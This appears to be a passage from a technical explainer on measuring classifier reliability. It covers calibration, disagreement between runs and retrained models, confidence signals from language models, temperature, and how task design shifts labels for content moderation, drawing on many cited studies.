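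3. The remaining fraction, 1 − q, are truly "no", and the network gets each of these wrong with probability q.
4. The expected error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is again 2q(1 − q).

In a calibrated group, the true labels have the same mix of "yes" and "no" as the labels of a randomly chosen network. A network therefore disagrees with the true labels as often as it disagrees with another network. Since these two rates are equal in every group, they are equal over all the items.

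Without calibration, the error rate no longer equals the disagreement rate. If the true fraction of "yes" items in a group is t, the error rate exceeds the disagreement rate by (2q − 1)(q − t). With q = 0.7 and t = 0.2, disagreement is still 42%, but the error rate is 62%. With q = 1 and t = 0.7, disagreement is zero and the error rate is 30%, as in the last row of the table.

The proof holds whatever the source of the randomness. Jiang and colleagues note that the result also covers a single network whose labels are drawn at random according to its probabilities, so it applies to repeated sampling from a language model. If the shares are calibrated, an evaluator could estimate the error rate of single runs without human labels by running the model twice.

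### How well the equality holds

Two networks that each misclassify a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none of them, if they make identical mistakes, to two-thirds, if they never err on the same image. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal found that the disagreement rate between networks trained on separate data was close to their error rate. Jiang and colleagues found much the same for networks trained on the same data. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Each row is an average over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 photos.

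| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training photos only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting values only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training photos only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The gap between error and disagreement was largest where calibration was worst, as the theory predicts. Jiang and colleagues' calibration error, which sums the mismatches for all ten classes, was about 0.05 in the first two rows and 0.10 in the last two.

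They also trained networks on one style of picture (photos, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general collection of images, the equality held approximately for all but three pairs of styles. One exception was training on photos and testing on sketches. A user with unlabelled sketches could not have known that this pair was an exception.

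Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. They show that the disagreement rate is the error rate one would predict by assuming the ensemble's own probabilities are correct. Those probabilities may be wrong on new data, and checking them requires labels, but anyone who has labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the published version of their paper.

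Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration is worst where disagreement is high. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test photos and on a second collection that mixes in photos from another source. All three of their calibration measures got worse on both collections as they included items with increasing disagreement, and calibration was worse overall on the second collection. Borderline items have high disagreement, so a classifier that is well calibrated on average may still be badly calibrated on them.

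Even so, the error rate rose almost in a straight line with disagreement in these tests, so disagreement was a good guide to which groups of items contained more errors. The reason wasn't clear from the calibration measures.

With more than two labels, an ordinary ECE of 0 doesn't guarantee that two runs disagree as often as a single run errs. The probabilities of the less likely labels must also be right. Suppose a model labels each item in a group "insult" in 60% of runs and "threat" in 40%, but 60% of the items are insults and the rest are harmless. The ECE is 0 because the most frequent label is right 60% of the time. Two runs disagree 48% of the time, but a single run errs 64% of the time.

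Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, looked at individual images instead of overall rates. They compared the variance of the networks' probabilities for each image with the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average probabilities and the correct answer. In large networks, the two were roughly equal for images that the ensemble classified correctly. For misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance, so the spread between networks understates the error on those images. The match was also weaker in small networks.

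Language models can be far from calibrated. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level, four-option science questions 50 times each. On average, 89% of its answers to a question were the same, but the most common answer was correct only 48% of the time. These figures imply that two runs disagreed at most about 21% of the time, while a single run was wrong at least 41% of the time. Using disagreement to estimate the error rate would have underestimated it by a factor of about two.

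Without calibration, disagreement between runs shows only that the average error rate is at least half the pair disagreement, which is the lower limit given earlier. A forum that wants to use the share of runs giving a label as a probability should label a sample of messages and check the calibration separately for borderline ones.

### Three confidence signals

An evaluator can count a language model's labels over repeated runs, read the probability of the label token, or ask the model to state its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other. The table draws partly on *CLSGen* (2026), which reviews the weaknesses of each method.

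| Signal | What it takes | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated runs | Many runs per item | Expensive, and noisy with few runs |
| Token probability | One run, if the provider reveals the probabilities | Misses variation in the reasoning before the label, and depends on how the label splits into tokens |
| Stated confidence | One run with a slightly longer answer | Often too high |

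For a one-token label produced without reasoning at a temperature of 1, the share of runs giving that label estimates its token probability. If the model gives "abusive" a probability of 0.6, about 60% of runs will produce that label. A hundred runs would estimate this probability to within about ten percentage points, although the model had already computed it in the first run. When the model reasons first, the run share and the token probability can differ widely, as in the earlier example where the final label had a token probability of 0.99 but appeared in only 60% of runs. The evaluator then needs repeated runs to estimate the share.

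Stated confidence is available from any provider but depends on the set-up. Reiter and colleagues found that models' stated confidence in their labels for offensive language was 6.6 percentage points lower, on average, when they labelled the same tweets in batches of six. These figures also tend to cluster on a few values, which makes it hard to set a threshold between them.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reduces the clustering by using the token probabilities of the digits in the stated figure. Suppose a model writes "95%", but the first digit had a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8. If the second digit is 5 either way, the expected figure is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85, or 91%. On four classification datasets with Qwen3-32B, this method picked out cases to reject about as well as asking for the confidence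 repeatedly.

Girrbach and colleagues similarly computed ratings by averaging the points on the scale, weighting each by its token probability. For their strongest models, these scores had an average correlation of about 0.6 with ratings from people or GPT-4. The correlation was much weaker when they asked the model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, because most of those probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A token probability can therefore be the same on every run and still be a poor measure of how borderline an item is.

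### Which signal is best

Experiments don't consistently favor one signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compares three signals on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The third signal is the probability the model assigns to its verdict when asked whether a proposed answer is true.

| Signal | Rank correlation with being right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated runs | 0.31 | 0.30 |
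| Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Probability that the answer is true | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The run share did best, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. The figures for stated confidence also cover only the 39 questions on which the researchers could read a confidence value. Averaging the signals' ranks lowered the expected calibration error to 0.13. This may be partly accidental, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 whatever the model does, and this model usually gets about half of these questions right.

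Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show why such comparisons conflict. They took answers from five open-weight models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

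The change also affected how well the token score picked out correct answers. Kim and Kang measured this by the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The token score reached 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Whether stated confidence looks better than the token score therefore depends on the prompt used for scoring, which some papers don't report. On ECE, the better of the two changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

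These were mostly questions with factual answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a model chooses from a short list of labels. The safest course for the forum is to measure the token probability with the exact prompt its live system uses, then compare the signals on its own labelled messages.

### Predicting how people would vote

Ni and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to predict human votes on five tasks, which covered hate speech, three questions about emotion, and preferences between chatbot answers. In one, the model estimated what proportion of annotators would choose a label. In the other, it gave the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers used the share of runs that gave the label.

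Stated proportions were better than run shares at predicting which items would divide people in 95% of 120 comparisons, and closer to the actual vote shares in 92.5%. They were better at predicting the majority label in only 28%. However, one version asked for the vote share and the other asked for the most likely label. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, a classifier that always answers the second question correctly will give "hateful" on every run, for a run share of 100%. The result is a good reason to ask for the vote share directly when that is the target, but weaker evidence about run shares in general.

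Reasoning models, which had extra training on problems with answers that a computer can check, did worse on the items that divided people most. Their estimates were closer to the votes than those of comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guideline and made its estimate as if everyone would apply it the same way. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step improved their estimates, so reasoning itself was probably not the cause.

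Small models trained on thousands of human labels often predicted disagreement better than much larger general ones. On a random sample of posts for the hate-speech task, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for the best small model and 0.46 for the best language model.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found that all three recent models they tested stated probabilities that were closer to human votes than a single label from the same answer, on both news sentences and hate speech. This is an easy test to pass, because a single label can match the votes exactly only when people are unanimous. A more telling test compared news sentences that a model had given the same label. Among sentences it called factual, and among those it called the writer's opinion, a higher stated probability generally went with a larger share of the five human votes. There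 was no such trend among sentences the models called mixed, where it would be most useful.

### What temperature changes

The share of runs giving a label becomes less extreme as the temperature rises. The table applies the earlier formula to three messages, each of which the model gives one of two one-token labels without reasoning first.

| Temperature | Message X | Message Y | Message Z |
|---|---|---|---|
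| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With two labels, changing the temperature never changes how the messages rank by run share, because it only rescales the gap between the labels' scores. If the shares at a temperature of 1 are calibrated, those at 0.5 are too extreme and those at 2 are too close to one half. At a temperature of 0, you can no longer tell from the shares which messages were close, except for any whose label flips between runs because of rounding. With several labels or a chain of reasoning, the order can shift somewhat, but the model still has no new information about any message.

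Raising the temperature can therefore make a model's variation look more human without making the model vary on the items people disagree about. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled for emotion by three to five people. Four language models labelled every comment ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers measured the distance between the share of a model's runs giving each label and the share of human votes for it, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They also used a rank correlation to measure how well the model's uncertainty tracked people's.

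| Model | Distance at temperature 0 | Distance at 1 | Correlation at 0 | Correlation at 0.3 | Correlation at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The distance fell for every model as the temperature rose. The correlation improved for three of them, mostly as soon as there was any sampling, but never got far above 0.2. A small model trained on the same kind of human labels reached a correlation of 0.47 and a distance of 0.30. Part of the distance is unavoidable, since votes from so few people give only a rough estimate, and the researchers deliberately included many comments on which people disagreed.

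An evaluator with human labels can choose the temperature that best fits them, a method called temperature scaling. For these models, temperature scaling reduced the distance by at most about 4%. A more flexible correction, which fits a separate curve for each emotion, reduced it by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3 8B.

Wang and Li used a limited sample of human labels to correct estimates, made from models' output, of how categories such as hate speech vary between sources. Without the correction, the models' stated probabilities gave more accurate estimates than single labels in only five of nine comparisons. With the correction, the probabilities did better in all nine, and one form of the correction cut the error by 3% to 21%.

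## When equally accurate trained models disagree about the same case

The forum's trained classifier scores the "genius" message 0.54 and labels it "abusive" on every run. Suppose the forum retrains the classifier on the same data with a different random seed, and the new version scores the message 0.47 and labels it "acceptable" on every run. Suppose also that the two versions are equally accurate. Whether the forum suspends the writer then depends on which seed it used, and running either version repeatedly would not reveal this.

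The seed matters because it usually determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Many different models fit the same data about equally well, and they can disagree on cases that the data don't settle. Changing the sample of training examples has a similar effect to changing the seed. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish between developers' deliberate choices, conventional choices, such as using a popular model, and arbitrary choices. The choice of seed is arbitrary because nobody can tell how it will affect the model's answer on a particular case until the model has been trained.

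Cooper, Lee and colleagues illustrate this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. They trained 100 simple models on different samples of the data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and churn

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define the problem relative to a baseline model, usually the one in use. The competing models are all models of a given type whose error rate is at most ε above the baseline's, and researchers often call this set the Rashomon set. The right ε depends on the application. Marx and colleagues recommend making it large enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in real use, since a small difference in measured accuracy may be due to chance.

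*Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single competing model disagrees with the baseline. *Churn* is the share of labels that change when an update replaces one model with another.

Suppose the forum uses model A and could use B or C instead. The invented figures show how the three models perform on 100 messages.

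| Number of messages | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | right | right | wrong |

Each model is 90% accurate. A and B disagree on 4 messages, and A and C on 12, so discrepancy is 12%. Ambiguity is 14%, because the last four rows contain 14 messages that B or C labels differently from A. If the forum replaced A with C, churn would be 12%, but accuracy would stay the same because six messages would gain a correct label and six would lose one.

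With two labels, one of the models must be wrong whenever they disagree, so discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 20% here. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, where the correct label is "positive" when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and applies a threshold, can get all four combinations right. The four best ones are each 75% accurate, but each misclassifies a different quarter of the cases. Any two therefore disagree on 50 cases, the maximum for their error rates, and no case gets the same label from all four.

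### Predictions of reoffending

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about re-arrest or failure to appear in court, each with 5,380 to 114,522 records. They found the linear classifier with the lowest training error. Then, for each person, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed that person's prediction. They counted the prediction as ambiguous if this second classifier's error rate was within one percentage point of the first classifier's.

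For re-arrest in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The baseline models were wrong about a third of the time, so equally accurate models could disagree with them on many cases.

The 44% is the share of people whose predictions are ambiguous, meaning that a deliberate search can find at least one model that reverses the prediction, even if a developer would be unlikely to produce that model. It doesn't mean that retraining would change 44% of the predictions. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models by a standard method with different settings, they found ambiguity of only 10% and discrepancy of 7%. Training a batch of models can therefore reveal a problem but not rule one out.

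Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extended the method to estimates of risk. They counted a case as ambiguous if some competing model moved its risk estimate by at least 20 percentage points, whether or not the label changed. They used seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice, and these are their results for three of them with a 1% tolerance:

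| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For apnoea, almost every patient's estimate could change by 20 points under some competing model, but switching to any one of those models would change at most 1.2% of the estimates by that much. The 1.2% figure might reassure a hospital planning an update, but a patient deciding how much to trust one estimate needs to know how far that estimate could change.

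Ambiguity was high for cases with a baseline risk near 50%. In one test on the breast cancer data, every case with a risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous. This fits the idea that models disagree mostly near the decision boundary, although the baseline risk is itself a model's estimate. In experiments with artificial data, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% as the two classes overlapped more, and unusual cases near the boundary were especially likely to be ambiguous.

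Both studies found large differences in ambiguity between groups. In predictions of violent re-arrest, Marx and colleagues found that ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. In the later study's re-arrest predictions, it was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans.

### Retraining on resampled data

Cooper and colleagues asked instead how often models from the same training process would disagree in practice. They used bootstrap retraining, which creates each new training set by resampling the training data with replacement. If the new set is as large as the original, it leaves out about 37% of the original examples. They typically trained 101 models this way and tested them on the same held-out cases, then repeated the procedure with ten different divisions of the data. Unlike Marx and colleagues, they didn't select models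 for accuracy.

Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models give a case the same label, which equals one minus the pair disagreement. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the COMPAS test cases scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so the label those people received depended largely on which training sample was used.

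They then built an ensemble that gives the majority label if self-consistency is at least 0.75 and otherwise abstains. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree. This simple version would abstain on almost half of the COMPAS cases, so they also tried a two-stage version in which each of the 101 voters is a majority vote of many models. These voters agree more often, so this version abstains less but makes more errors.

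On a census dataset, a single random forest mislabelled 17% of cases on average. The simple ensemble was wrong on 8% of the cases it labelled, and the two-stage ensemble on 14%. The error rate was close to 40% on the cases where the simple ensemble abstained, so the labels it withheld were mostly little better than guesses.

The researchers also compared error rates between groups. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. The first two rows are for random forests, and the third is for logistic regression.

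| Data and comparison | Average of single models | Simple ensemble | Two-stage ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, false negatives, men and women | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives, Hispanic or Latino applicants and others | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, false positives, white and non-white defendants | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The figures support a narrower claim than Cooper and colleagues' conclusion that reducing arbitrariness brings most of these tasks close to equal error rates. Two of the three gaps were small before ensembling, and the mortgage gap grew afterwards, even though errors fell for both groups. The most notable result is that individual models' error rates for each group varied so widely that a study using only a few models could report a large gap by chance.

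The average gaps are small, but a single deployed model may have a much larger one. The ensemble gaps leave out the cases on which the ensemble abstained. On the census data, the simple ensemble abstained more often for men, so part of the difference between the groups appears in the abstentions instead of the errors.

Self-consistency on COMPAS was almost identical for white and non-white defendants, whereas Marx and colleagues found a wide racial gap in ambiguity for violent re-arrest. The studies used different models and versions of the data, but they also measured different things. Searching for the worst case among equally accurate models can change a much larger share of predictions in one group than in another, even when ordinary retraining affects both groups about equally.

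### Fine-tuned language models

Developers often build text classifiers by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues fine-tuned one model 40 times to detect toxic posts, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. They did the same with a second model, keeping 16 of 20 versions, and tested both sets on four collections of posts.

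At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of posts, and at least two of the 16 on 23.9%. The average pair disagreed on far fewer posts, 8.3% in the set of 35 and 6.9% in the set of 16. The figures for the 35 versions are roughly what you would get if every disputed post split them 30 to 5. The actual splits must have varied, but saying "a third of decisions are arbitrary" makes the typical dispute sound much closer than it was.

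The posts were also harder than ordinary traffic. The reference model's accuracy was 83% on one collection but 58% to 68% on the other three. Many of the posts were toxic only by implication or came from a collection designed to challenge such models.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned a similar model with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two versions disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. Agreement between versions ranged from 68% to 98% across the tasks, but accuracy on the task with 68% agreement had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points, so those versions were not equally accurate.

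Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned language models on records written out as sentences, such as credit applications. They trained 40 versions for each setting and allowed a two-point difference in accuracy. With 512 training examples, at least two versions disagreed on 23% of German credit cases, where accuracy averaged 72%. In a dataset about cars, where accuracy averaged 94%, at least two versions disagreed on 8% of cases.

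A model's confidence doesn't always indicate which predictions would stay the same after retraining, so Hamman and colleagues propose a test that needs only one model. The test makes small random changes to the model's internal representation of a case, usually 30 times. The score is the average probability of the original label across the altered versions, minus the average size of the change in that probability. If the original probability is 0.9 and every altered version gets 0.7, the score is 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. On census data, the rank correlation with pair disagreement across the 40 trained models was 0.96 for this score and 0.62 for confidence. On the German credit data, confidence did slightly better, at 0.57 against 0.54.

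On a large hospital dataset, 20% of predictions had high confidence but a low stability score. Hamman and colleagues trained only one model there, so this figure doesn't show how many of those predictions would change with retraining. The score takes little computation and can be used to choose cases for closer study, but an evaluator should retrain the model at least a few times to check it.

Retraining with different seeds may also miss other sources of disagreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several kinds of randomness in training. The kinds that produced the most near-optimal models didn't necessarily produce the most ambiguity, so the number of good models doesn't reliably indicate how many cases they disagree on. Ambiguity also levelled off as the tolerance grew, which suggests that a fairly small group of good models can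 reveal most of the disagreement.

### What an update changes

Most people who experience this kind of disagreement do so when a company updates its model. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn, the share of cases that get a different answer, could be as low as 1% if the new model only corrects errors, or as high as 19% if it corrects all the old errors and makes new ones on 9% of cases.

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, tested whether disagreement between versions of the current model predicts which labels an update will change. They trained neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data. A small update, from 95% of the training data to all of it, changed 0.7% to 2.9% of labels, while a large update, from half the data to all of it, changed 4.2% to 5.8%. Versions of the old model had already disagreed on 73% to 85% of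 the cases whose labels changed in the small update, and on 47% to 68% of those whose labels changed in the large one.

A company can therefore identify many of the people an update will affect before it has the new data. It will miss more of them when the data change substantially, because the new data can support different answers. Such changes may be improvements, so churn isn't necessarily a fault.

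### Is the decision arbitrary?

Gomez and colleagues compare a moderation model with a judge who decides some cases by tossing a coin. Under the human rights principles they apply, any restriction on speech should follow from a rule, and the person affected should be able to challenge it. If a model trained with one random seed removes a post and a model trained with another would have left it up, the rule doesn't explain the difference. The person who wrote the post can't discover this by examining the deployed model alone, because it only shows up in comparison with models the company never deployed. On this view, the procedure is unfair even if the label is correct.

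One reply is that any decision rule must draw a line somewhere. An exam with a pass mark of 60 fails someone with 59, although 58 might have been just as reasonable. We don't usually call that result objectionably arbitrary, provided the same mark applies to everyone. A deployed classifier also applies one boundary to everyone. If retraining changes only the labels of messages like the "genius" one, the models' boundaries may all be acceptable ways to divide a vague category.

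The comparison with an exam has limits. Examiners can announce the pass mark in advance, but nobody can announce a classifier's boundary in a form that users could follow. Moving the pass mark never puts a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one, whereas two equally accurate models may rank the same cases differently. In the example with two features, the correct label isn't vague, but the models still disagree because that type of model is too simple for the task.

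Ganesh and colleagues argue that arbitrariness is less worrying when people have equivalent alternatives. A job applicant rejected by one company's model can apply elsewhere, and some variation between companies may even help, because otherwise the same people could be rejected everywhere. People facing legal or medical decisions often have no such alternative.

### What would decide between them

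To choose between the two arguments, the forum could train 35 versions of the classifier, list the messages they label differently, and have new moderators label those messages in a blind check like the one described earlier. If the moderators disagree with each other about these messages, that supports the reply about drawing lines. If they agree, the classifier's labels depend on accidents of training even though the forum's rule already settles these cases.

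Gomez and colleagues made a similar comparison using existing human labels. Their models disagreed more on posts that people had labeled differently, but they also disagreed on posts with unanimous labels. Borderline cases can therefore explain only some of the disagreements. A larger panel of labelers would give a fairer test, since some of the posts with unanimous labels may have been borderline.

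The forum should also apply the earlier tests for a shifted threshold and a changed criterion. The reply about drawing lines covers versions that differ only in strictness, but not versions that rank the messages differently.

Another test is whether the disagreement can be reduced. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes correcting examples whose labels no good model can predict, using held-out data to fix local biases, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree about similar cases. If steps like these, or more training data, make the versions agree with one another and with the moderators, the original disagreement was an avoidable flaw.

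Predictions such as re-arrest have to be checked against what happens later, because a panel of judges can't know who will reoffend. An evaluator could take the people on whom retrained models disagree and compare the re-arrest rates of those the deployed model labelled high risk and those it labelled low risk. If the rates are the same, the outcomes don't support the model's distinction between the groups. If the high-risk group's rate is clearly higher, the distinction has some basis, but the court must still decide whether the difference is large enough to justify treating the groups differently.

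## When a classifier repeats itself but is still wrong

A repeat test can't reveal a mistake that a classifier makes every time, such as labelling "I felt like such an idiot in that meeting" as abusive. Evaluators therefore also need to change the set-up while keeping the items the same, and to compare the labels with an external standard, such as human judgments.

### Seven models and twelve task designs

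Reiter and colleagues did both in their study of tweets. The 12 task designs described earlier all used the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech. They varied the batching, the request for confidence, and whether the model judged the two categories separately or together. When it judged them together, the order of the categories also varied. Seven models labeled 3,000 tweets three times under each design, all at a temperature of 1, producing about 756,000 labels for each category.

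The median kappas, as mentioned earlier, were 0.91 between runs, 0.76 between designs and 0.54 against the human majority. These are the averages for each model:

| Model | Between runs | Between designs | Against the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
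| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Llama 4 was the most repeatable model, but four others agreed with people more often. Some pairs of designs also matched very poorly, which the averages don't show. For Mistral Large 3, kappa was 0.90 for the most similar pair of designs and 0.46 for the least similar. If anything, the figures understate the effect of the design, because the comparison between designs used each model's majority label over three runs, which removes some random variation.

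### Why the margin of error grows so much

Reiter and colleagues calculated the share of tweets labelled offensive for every combination of model, design and run, which gave 252 estimates from the same tweets. They treated each estimate as the sum of an overall average, separate effects of the model and the design, an extra effect of combining the two, and a remainder that varied between runs. The spread of each effect shows how much uncertainty it adds.

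All figures in the table are in percentage points. Each margin is half the width of a 95% interval that accounts for the source in that row and those in the rows above it. The task design row combines the general effect with the model-specific one.

| Source of variation | Offensive: standard deviation | Offensive: margin | Hate speech: standard deviation | Hate speech: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
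| Sample of tweets | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| Run | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 11.1 | 5.72 | 11.4 |
| Model | 3.25 | 12.8 | 6.93 | 17.7 |

When sources of error are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add. For offensive language, 0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25² = 42.6. The combined standard deviation is the square root of that, 6.5, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or 12.8. The sample of tweets contributes only 0.56 of the 42.6, so the usual margin of error, which counts only that source, leaves out nearly all the uncertainty.

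Random flips between runs largely cancel out in a total, but a change of design tends to push many borderline tweets the same way. For example, showing the tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. Labelling 30,000 tweets instead of 3,000 would reduce the margin only from 12.8 points to 12.7.

No single correction would work for every model, because batching raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of offensive tweets by 20 points but hardly affected GPT-5.4's. Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, probably accounts for a good part of the variance from design choices, so users of stronger models may face less. No single design choice moved GPT-5.4's share of offensive tweets by more than 2.2 points.

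The 12.8-point margin applies to someone who picks one of these models and designs without a reason to prefer it. A forum that only wants to know whether abuse is rising could keep using the same model and design and ignore a constant shift, but it would still have to check that the shift is the same for every month or group it compares.

### Human labellers and changes of design

People's labels also depend on how they are asked for them. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected under five versions of the labelling task. Across versions, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for the share labelled offensive and 2.7 for the share labelled hate speech. None of these versions asked people how confident they were, so the fair comparison is with the six model designs that also didn't ask for confidence. Across those six designs, the standard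 deviation was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures.

The paper also compares total variance with sampling variance, and there the gap looks much larger. Total variance is 13 to 15 times sampling variance for people, and 77 and 111 times for models. But the model figures include variance from the choice of model, which has no counterpart in the human figures. The human and model versions also differed in other ways, so even the smaller ratios are rough.

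A pilot with human labellers wouldn't have shown how the models would respond. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points when offensive language came first.

### What stated confidence tracks

An evaluator might be able to skip the set-up test if a model's stated confidence showed which labels would change under another design. Reiter and colleagues compared stated confidence with four targets, using the expected calibration error described earlier, where 0 is a perfect match.

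| Target | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and design, another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Same model, another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| One human labeller | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| Human majority | 0.160 | 0.111 |

Confidence matched agreement between designs best, but this may partly be because that agreement happened to fall near the models' usual level of confidence. Most models' average confidence was between about 80% and 95%, somewhat lower than the rate at which their runs agreed and much higher than the rate at which people agreed with them.

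Confidence was more useful for ranking tweets. The researchers compared tweets whose majority label changed between designs with tweets whose label didn't, and measured how often the tweet that changed had the lower average confidence. It did in 93% of comparisons for GPT-5.4 but only about 70% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50% by chance. A forum could use a good model's confidence to choose messages for a second look, but not to estimate how far its total would move. Asking for confidence also changes the labels.

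### Changes of wording

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording almost constant, so their margins leave out variation caused by wording. Liu (2026) tested the effect of wording in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* by writing 20 versions of the same instructions for each of two tasks and running them at temperature 0. In one task, GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a number or a place. Its accuracy was 81% when it was told to examine the meaning of the question, and 55% when it was asked what kind of answer the questioner would expect. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 39% to 76%.

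The other task was to rate political claims on a six-point scale of truthfulness. The average closeness to the correct rating hardly changed with the wording of the instructions, and Liu concludes that rewording has little effect on tasks based on factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because many individual ratings did change. Two versions of the instructions gave exactly the same rating for only 46% to 71% of claims.

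Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, automate this kind of test. Their software calculates Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs of one prompt, then across rewordings that a paraphrasing program generates. The paraphrasing program's temperature controls how far the rewordings stray from the original. Instability is a warning sign when the rewordings keep the original meaning, but it means little at high temperatures, where some rewordings are nonsense.

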